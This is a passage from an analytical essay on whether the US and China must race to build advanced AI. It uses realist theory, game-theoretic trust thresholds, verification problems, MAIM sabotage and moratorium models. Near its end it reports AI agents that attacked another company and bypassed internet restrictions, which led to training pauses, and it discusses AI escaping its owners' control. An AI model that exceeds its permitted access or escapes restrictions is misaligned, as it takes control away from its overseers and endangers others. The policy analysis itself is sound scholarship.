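Some reasons people give for racing belong to none of the four kinds. The most important is that a treaty on AI could not be verified. This can be true whether China is greedy or frightened, and whether AI is decisive or just useful. Glaser would treat it as a claim about information and military conditions. It is a strong reason for caution about agreements, but it applies mainly to restraint that depends on a promise. A government can still adopt safety rules that it would want whatever its rival did.

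Other arguments for speed, if sound, would give even a world government with no rival a reason to hurry. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report the argument that AGI could cure diseases and make people richer, so it is better to have it early. They also report the argument that researchers can learn to control advanced AI only by working with it, so slower development would also slow safety research. These are not arguments about international competition, although people often use them alongside arguments that are.

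Aschenbrenner's wish for a lead that would give the United States time to work on safety is harder to classify as offensive or defensive realism. If the United States got two years ahead and then used those two years to test its systems, it would be giving up the lead it had raced to gain. An offensive realist would find this puzzling, since the lead was supposed to make the country secure. The plan makes sense only if AI itself is a danger that might be worse than losing some of the lead.

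The moral version of the argument doesn't fit well either. Someone may want democracies to win because they would treat the rest of the world better, even if no democracy's own security were at stake. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum separate this from the argument from national self-interest and note that it requires more, because its proponents must show that the world would be much better off if a particular country won, including that the country would not abuse its power.

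Finally, some advocates of speed obviously stand to gain from it. OpenAI has argued that certain rules, such as limits on using copyrighted material, would damage American prospects in the race with China. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has stressed the importance of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals." That doesn't make them wrong, but Jack Snyder's account of Imperial Germany shows how a policy can look like a national necessity when it is really what several powerful groups each wanted for their own reasons.

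Government statements may also be less about security than they sound. Dodge and Hochberg complain that the AI Action Plan mentions China only twice, and that the first Trump administration's national security strategy was much tougher on China than the November 2025 one. They also object to the 2026 National Defense Strategy's claim that "a decent peace" with China is possible. A government that believed offensive realism left it no choice but to compete would be unlikely to publish that claim.

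### Offensive realism applied to AI

Maurizio Tinnirello's 2019 book chapter, "Offensive Realism and the Insecure Structure of the International System," explicitly applies Mearsheimer's theory to AI and links AI to global hegemony. Rendall and colleagues cite the chapter when they write that a state that gained a decisive advantage from superintelligence could take international relations "from anarchy to hierarchy."

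That would be a large change to the theory. Mearsheimer allows only one exception to the rule that no state can dominate the whole world, which is overwhelming nuclear superiority. A decisive advantage in AI would be another. A great power that believed such an advantage was possible would have much more to gain from competing, since winning could end its insecurity for good, and much more to fear from coming second.

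But then the argument for a race depends mostly on the claim about AI. Without that claim, the theory implies that states should seek regional hegemony and compete steadily, with AI as one source of power among several. Mearsheimer's own remarks don't include the claim. He told Global Times that AI would not change the tragedy because there would still be no night watchman. But a state with a decisive advantage could become one, whether or not other states wanted its protection. He also repeated in 2026 that neither the United States nor China can become a global hegemon.

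Anyone who relies on offensive realism has to apply it to both sides. Mearsheimer says he would advise Xi Jinping to push the United States out of East Asia. By the same reasoning, if anarchy obliges the United States to race for AI, it also obliges China to race, and China's doing so would not be a sign of bad intentions. Aschenbrenner, Dodge and Hochberg instead treat Chinese ambitions as the reason the United States has to act.

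### When being ahead is the goal

The claim that dominance is worth having for its own sake is respectable among realists, though Mearsheimer and Glaser don't make it. In *Addressing the China Challenge*, Kirshner (2023) defends classical realism, the older school that included Morgenthau. He thinks that most great powers are extremely secure most of the time and that rising powers also want status, prestige and deference. If he is right, the United States and China might race for AI because both want to be first, and their leaders could choose not to.

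The running example shows how quickly concern for relative position produces competition. Suppose a state values its own payoff minus k times its rival's. It cares only about its own payoff if k is 0, and only about the difference between the two payoffs if k is 1. The basic payoffs are unchanged, with L at 1 and D at 0.

Mutual restraint with a security seeker gives each side 2, so the state now values it at 2 − 2k. If the state arms alone against a security seeker, it gets 1 and the rival gets −1, so it values that outcome at 1 + k. If a greedy rival exploits it, it gets −1 and the rival gets 2, which it values at −1 − 2k. Mutual arming is still worth 0. Restraint is therefore better when

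t(2 − 2k) − (1 + 2k)(1 − t) > t(1 + k),

which, for k below one third, rearranges to

t > (1 + 2k)/(2 − k).

| Weight on the rival's payoff (k) | Trust must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.63 |
| 0.2 | 0.78 |
| 0.3 | 0.94 |
| 1/3 or more | No level of trust is enough |

Restraint becomes impossible if a state minds its rival's gain even a third as much as it welcomes its own. If it minds that gain as much as it welcomes its own (k = 1), mutual restraint and mutual arming are both worth 0, so the two states have nothing to gain from an agreement. A model that gives states this goal will always predict a race, but only because its author has assumed one.

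Mearsheimer's advice on trade implies a k above zero. Taiwan News reports him saying that the question is always "Who gets hurt more?" and that the United States should accept minimal damage to its own economy to do serious damage to China's. A measure that costs the United States 1 and China 5 is worthwhile when k is above 0.2.

His reason is that China can turn wealth into military power. For a security seeker, then, k is an estimate of how much a rival's gains will threaten it later, rather than a fixed preference. That estimate depends on the rival's motives and on how easily the rival can attack. It should be low for gains such as better cancer treatment and higher for gains in cyberwarfare. Glaser remarks that a state can be safer when its adversary is safer, which suggests that k is negative for some gains. A government that simply wants to be ahead would use the same high k for all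 gains, which is one way to distinguish it from a security seeker.

Competition over AI can also arise among actors who neither fear each other nor care about relative position. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that the cost of running AI systems is falling faster than people can learn to check their work. Firms then have a reason to deploy systems that nobody has properly verified, because they keep the profits while others bear much of the risk. Catalini and colleagues want governments to adopt liability rules that make firms pay for the harm. Governments that race each other may impose similar risks on the rest of the world, but no court can make them pay, so they would have to agree on the rules themselves.

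## Whether AI meets the conditions that would compel a race

Under Glaser's theory, a security seeker has a strong reason to race for AI if a rival's lead would leave it defenseless, if nobody can tell peaceful AI from military AI, or if the rival is probably greedy. Unlike battleships, AI also poses the danger that its builders might lose control of it.

### Whether a lead would be decisive

A decisive strategic advantage in AI would have to leave even a nuclear power defenseless, which no state has managed since 1945. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that this would require a very fast gain in military power, since rivals could match a gradual one with their own projects. The AI would also have to stop a nuclear-armed rival from retaliating.

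The leap could be fast if AI systems help design their successors. Rendall and colleagues quote a forecast that "a century's worth of technological progress in a decade seems likely" if developers keep scaling AI up. At that pace, a state one year ahead would have a lead equal to ten years of ordinary progress. It might use that lead to find its rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or to build a missile defense that stops every missile.

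In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), James Fearon argues that AI would probably not cancel nuclear deterrence. His example is North Korea, which has a tiny economy and 7 percent as many people as the United States. Before it had nuclear weapons, it could not have held off a determined great power without a strong ally. Now the United States can't safely invade it, despite having thousands more warheads. So even if AI made America or China several times richer, neither could use that wealth to conquer the other.

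Fearon compares conflict between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which depends on size, strength and skill. He says conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can outbid the stronger side.

AI could end nuclear deterrence only by enabling a state to destroy nearly all of a rival's nuclear weapons before launch or intercept nearly all of them in flight. A disarming strike would have to hit submarines, bombers, mobile launchers and buried stores at about the same time. It would involve thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse against the real enemy. If 1,000 independent steps each had a 99.9 percent chance of working, the chance that all of them would work is only 37 percent. Backups would improve those odds, but nobody could know by how much before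 the strike.

Missile defense has a similar problem, because the other side can change how it delivers its bombs. Fearon suggests missiles that change course unpredictably, underwater drones, and small devices smuggled into the enemy's country in advance. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the United States could keep its missile submarines in Lake Superior, and Russia could keep its own in Lake Baikal.

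One can always imagine an AI that defeats each of these measures. Fearon replies that if AI could have any power we can imagine, even racing would make little sense, since nobody could trust their own government with it. That is a good answer about AI with unlimited power, but it doesn't settle what a very capable system could do within a few months. Some of his countermeasures take time to build, and a state whose rival leapt ahead quickly would not have that time. However, missile submarines and mobile launchers already exist, and a state that fears such a leap can prepare before it comes.

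Fearon also accepts that AI could matter a great deal in smaller conflicts. Better targeting might help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He guesses that AI will favor the defender in conventional war generally, because attackers have to expose themselves as they cross ground.

The dispute is partly about how low the risk of a breakthrough must be for a state to show restraint. In the earlier nuclear example, a 5 percent chance of a breakthrough that would let the rival disarm the state raised the level of trust the state needs for restraint to 0.83. The state needs only about 0.52 if the chance is 1 percent, and 0.91 if it is 10 percent. Fearon's arguments make 1 percent more believable than 10 percent, but they can't rule out such a breakthrough.

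### What leaders believe about AI

In the same collection, Karl Mueller points out that leaders will act on what they believe AI can do. If Chinese leaders thought an American company was about to produce a technology that would neutralize their nuclear deterrent, they might attack its data centers or power supply, even if the technology would never have worked. Mueller compares the position they might be in to Japan's in 1941.

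A false belief can also start a race. A government that puts the chance of a disarming breakthrough at 10 percent will race against a rival it trusts at 0.85, even if the true chance is 1 percent. Mueller therefore advises the leading country not to exaggerate how much AI will add to its military power. He doubts that the American government could do much to prevent such exaggeration, because companies seeking investors have strong reasons to make large claims.

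China's leaders may not hold such beliefs. Mueller thinks they might be content to follow closely behind, expecting to use American advances more effectively than the Americans do. Attacking American laboratories would then be counterproductive, although spying on them would be a priority.

Two other contributors disagree about whether a faster race would help. Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period in which nobody knows how far the others have got, so a faster and more transparent race could make states safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed encourages companies and governments to cut corners on safety. Kreps's argument depends on the race being transparent, but a state that expects AI to be decisive has a strong reason to hide its progress.

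### The dead zone for arms control

Restraint is easier when a state can see what its rival is building. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that two features of AI make such monitoring unusually hard. Civilian and military AI look much the same, so inspectors would have to look closely to check whether a state was keeping a promise of restraint. AI is also used throughout the economy and the armed forces, so a close inspection would reveal secrets unrelated to the promise.

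Nuclear technology has only the first of these problems. A nuclear plant can support a power program or a bomb program, so inspectors have to go inside, but they learn little about the country's tanks and aircraft. With AI, inspectors might need to see a model's code, its training data and how its owners use it, which could expose military weaknesses and valuable commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control. States in this position may forgo agreements that both would like, because inspections would reduce their security more than the agreements would improve it.

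They expect AI to put other weapons in the dead zone too. A warship needs quarters and life support for its crew, which help identify it as a warship. If AI replaced the crew, a cargo ship could carry missiles and look like any other cargo ship.

Vaynman and Volpe think attempts to limit AI itself will fail. They propose instead that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to keep military AI visibly different from civilian AI. Military systems might have to carry digital watermarks, run on special chips or stay on separate networks. Members would provide military AI or security guarantees only to those who followed these rules, much as nuclear suppliers demand safeguards from their customers.

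Their historical example is the long-range rocket. In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union deployed missiles and space rockets in the same way. By the 1970s, they kept missiles in underground silos hardened to survive an attack, while space rockets stood above ground and used liquid fuel. This made the two kinds of rocket easy to tell apart, though neither government did it to help inspectors.

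A watermark is less reliable than a silo because it identifies only the systems that a state has declared. A greedy state could mark half its AI-guided drones and hide the rest. The rule would therefore work only if inspectors could find unmarked AI in weapons, which is the original problem. Special chips might be more useful if other states could trace them. The proposal also concerns weapons that use AI, so it would not limit a race to AGI.

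Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about limiting that race. They say a project to build superintelligence would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the wider economy, so states could verify a ban on one. Their argument fits a separate government project better than a company that trains its most advanced models to sell, and Vaynman and Volpe expect companies to stay in the lead.

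Brundage suggests that states track computing power. It is feasible to know where most advanced chips are because their supply chain is concentrated, and each chip can carry out only so many calculations per second. Inspectors could then check how much of a country's large-scale computing the chips' owners can explain. He concedes that outward signs alone probably won't show whether the computing is civilian or military. A cap on the largest training runs would apply to both, so inspectors would not need to tell them apart. But companies would have to give up profitable products, which would make the cap expensive for governments to accept.

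### The signals of 2026

If a government can't see what its rival is building, it has to rely more on evidence of the rival's motives. Few of the acts of 2026 were costly signals in Kydd's sense.

In September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of advanced AI and to create a channel for reporting incidents. The two governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026), are nearly the same, except that the White House calls the subject "super intelligence." Before the presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries also expected to share ways of testing advanced models before release. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he warned against "illusions"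 about their differences.

After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the talks included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or be monitored.

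A greedy state could take all of these steps without giving up much. It wants early warning of accidents as much as a security seeker does, and it also wants weapons it can control. The steps therefore reveal little about a state's motives, though they may still be useful. For example, an incident channel could keep a government from mistaking a runaway AI system for a deliberate attack.

The United States also tightened its chip controls on the day the presidents met in Shenzhen, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The rule requires licenses for shipping advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, to stop Chinese companies from using them through data centers there. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The rule limits American sales, so it is more than talk, but it doesn't show that the United States is greedy, because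 a frightened security seeker would also want to keep the best chips from its rival.

Trump suggested in the same week that the United States might sell China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. That would bring in money and preserve the American lead, so a greedy state would want to do it.

The White House's AI accord mainly concerns how American companies control their own systems. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it voluntarily. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the deadlines that officials and signers discussed on December 3. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 to monitor the safety of their models. They are to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, and will aim to have an independent board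 committee review their compliance. These commitments would not limit how fast the United States could develop AI.

The AI laboratories' pauses were a larger sacrifice than any of these promises. In August, OpenAI said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In September it stopped more of its work, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. But a company, not a government, made these decisions, and it did so after its AI agents had attacked another company or escaped their restrictions. Even a government seeking dominance would want its laboratories to stop in such cases, because it can't dominate anyone with AI it doesn't control. The pauses are therefore stronger evidence that AI is dangerous than that American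 intentions are peaceful.

To signal convincingly that it does not seek dominance, a state would have to give up something that a state seeking dominance would badly want. The United States could let Chinese inspectors into its largest data centers, or accept a cap on training that allowed China to catch up. Mueller also mentions deliberately leaving American AI facilities vulnerable to attack. All of these would be very hard to accept while trust is low. Kydd's model suggests starting with a smaller step, such as letting Chinese experts observe safety tests on an advanced American AI system. China could do the same, and its willingness would be evidence about its own motives.

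### The hazard of racing

Katzke and Futerman assume, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would be decisive and that states put their survival first. They argue that these same assumptions make a race extremely dangerous. A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a reason to attack before its opponent's project succeeds. An AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its owner if it escaped control. If the owner kept control, whoever commanded the AI could probably ignore the country's courts and elections.

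To win the race, a state would have to survive all three dangers. If it had an independent 80 percent chance of surviving each one, its chance of surviving all three would be only 51 percent. Katzke and Futerman don't claim to know how likely a loss of control is, so the real figure could be much higher or lower. Their argument about war is also weaker if Fearon is right, because Chinese leaders would have less reason to attack an American project if they understood that it couldn't disarm China.

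They conclude that racing is a trust dilemma, which is another name for the stag hunt. The running example can show when this is true. Let H stand for a hazard that strikes everyone if anyone races. A state then suffers H in every outcome except mutual restraint. With t as trust, L as the loss from being exploited and D as the cost of mutual competition, it can expect

- from restraint, 2t − (L + H)(1 − t);
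- from racing, t − D(1 − t) − H.

A state that races always creates the hazard. One that shows restraint suffers it only if its rival races, which has probability 1 − t. For L greater than D, restraint is better when

t > (L − D)/(1 + L − D + H).

| Hazard from racing (H) | Trust must exceed, if L = 9 and D = 0 | Trust must exceed, if L = 99 and D = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 9 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
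| 90 | 0.09 | 0.52 |

A government that is 60 percent sure its rival is a security seeker should race if L is 9 and there is no hazard, but it should show restraint if H is 9.

The hazard can also turn the prisoner's dilemma that advocates of racing describe back into a stag hunt. If a state that races alone gets v, the 1 in the formula becomes 2 − v. Without a hazard, no amount of trust justifies restraint once v reaches 2, but a hazard raises that limit to 2 + H. If v is 4, L is 9, D is 0 and H is 9, trust above about 0.56 is enough to justify restraint.

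But if trust is zero, restraint is never the better choice in this version of the game, no matter how large H is. The rival will race and create the hazard anyway, so a state that holds back loses L without preventing the hazard. This changes if a second racer makes the hazard worse, perhaps because two close rivals take more risks than one with a comfortable lead. D then includes the extra hazard. If L is 9 and D would otherwise be 5, an extra hazard of more than 4 makes restraint better even against a rival that is certain to race. But a ruthless rival could exploit this, as in the game of Chicken.

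H also changes the argument for a state that puts survival above almost everything else. If L and H are equal and both enormous, the trust it needs before holding back is close to 0.5 instead of 1. But H depends on how likely the disaster is, because it is an expected loss. If racing has a 15 percent chance of causing a disaster as bad as being exploited, H is only 0.15 times L, and the state needs trust of about 0.87. A state that fears destruction by its rival would still need to be fairly sure of that rival to hold back.

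### A moratorium out of self-interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), uses game theory to model two states that choose either to race toward superintelligence or to pause. In the model, racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, while pausing adds none. The best choice depends on how far ahead the leading state is, how much of the benefit goes to the winner, how bad a catastrophe would be, and how uncertain it is that anyone can build superintelligence.

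The model has four possible situations, which Roussel and colleagues call worlds (they are unrelated to Jervis's).

| World | What the states do | When it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Both fear a catastrophe so much that racing offers them no real gain |
| Trust | Both pause if they trust each other, and otherwise both race | Both prefer a mutual pause, but neither wants to pause alone |
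| Subversion | The leader pauses and the other races | The leader fears a catastrophe more than losing, while the other sees a chance to overtake it |
| Preemption | Both race | Both fear falling behind more than they fear a catastrophe |

Roussel and colleagues find that a mutual pause is easier to sustain when the winner's prize is smaller and when there is moderate uncertainty about who could win. States are most likely to race when they are nearly level. This is discouraging if Vaynman and Volpe are right that the United States and China are moving toward rough parity. If Fearon is right, though, the prize is smaller than advocates of racing think.

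A simpler calculation shows roughly how bad a catastrophe must be for pausing to be the better choice. Suppose racing leads to either victory or catastrophe, and pausing brings neither gain nor loss. If the risk of catastrophe is 15 percent, pausing is better only if catastrophe is more than 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, times as bad as victory is good. If the risk is 5 percent, catastrophe must be more than 19 times as bad.

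Such calculations depend heavily on the size of the risk, which nobody knows. Roussel and colleagues base their figure on surveys of experts, whose median estimates of the chance of human extinction are often around 5 percent. In an earlier survey, the estimated chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31 percent. Fifteen percent is a reasonable assumption.

Roussel and colleagues admit that there currently seems to be little room for a moratorium. They expect more room as people come to see AI as more dangerous, and they cite a poll in which 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But the model depends on what governments believe, and opinion polls are weak evidence of that, particularly for China. Trump seems less worried than the public. VOA reports that in Shenzhen he called AI "almost completely good", though he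 added that it has some bad elements.

A government that recognizes the hazard also has to consider whether its rival does. Suppose the government is 85 percent sure that its rival is a security seeker, L and H are both 9, and D is 0. It should hold back if a security-seeking rival would also hold back. But if only half of such rivals take the hazard seriously enough to do so, the chance of mutual restraint falls to about 43 percent, below the 47 percent the government needs.

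The US-China dialogue could be more useful for sharing evidence of AI systems escaping control than for signaling motives. Sharing such evidence might make each government more convinced that racing is dangerous and that the other knows it. But each would also suspect the other of exaggerating to slow its rival down, so evidence that both could check for themselves would help much more than warnings.

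### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose discouraging a race through Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a name modeled on mutual assured destruction. This approach requires less trust. If one state tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals sabotage its project, first with covert attacks and, if necessary, by bombing its data centers. Because each state expects this response, none tries to dominate the others.

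In the running example, sabotage reduces L because a state that holds back can still stop a rival that races. If sabotage works seven times in ten, L falls from 9 to 2.7, and the trust needed for restraint falls from 0.90 to 0.73. But if sabotage also has a 10 percent chance of starting a war in which the state loses 50, the expected loss rises by 5. This brings L to 7.7 and the trust needed to about 0.89, almost as high as without sabotage. MAIM therefore works best if states rarely have to carry out the threat.

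Katzke and Futerman think a state might persuade itself that a limited attack would lead only to a limited war. Fearon thinks the chance of a decisive AI weapon is too small to justify any preemptive attack. In the dead zone, a government may also be unable to tell a bid for dominance from an ordinary commercial project. It may attack a company building an office assistant if it acts early, or respond too late if it waits for clear evidence.

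Mueller doubts that the threat of sabotage in return would deter the losing side, which might sacrifice its own weaker AI industry to destroy a stronger one. Small attacks are also hard to trace, so a state may expect to get away with them. The American AI industry is so large and spread out that a few minor attacks might not slow it much.

MAIM also requires each state to leave its AI projects exposed, although every state has good reasons to protect them. Mueller notes that most ways of protecting AI facilities pose little threat to anyone else, which normally makes such measures attractive to a security seeker. Under MAIM, other states could see the same measures as preparation for a bid for dominance.

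Brundage would use the threat of force more narrowly, against states that violate safety standards they have agreed with others and so create a clear and imminent danger. A government would then know which acts could bring an attack, whereas under MAIM it has to guess what its rivals will tolerate. But his approach requires an agreement and a way to verify it, and MAIM was partly meant to work without either.
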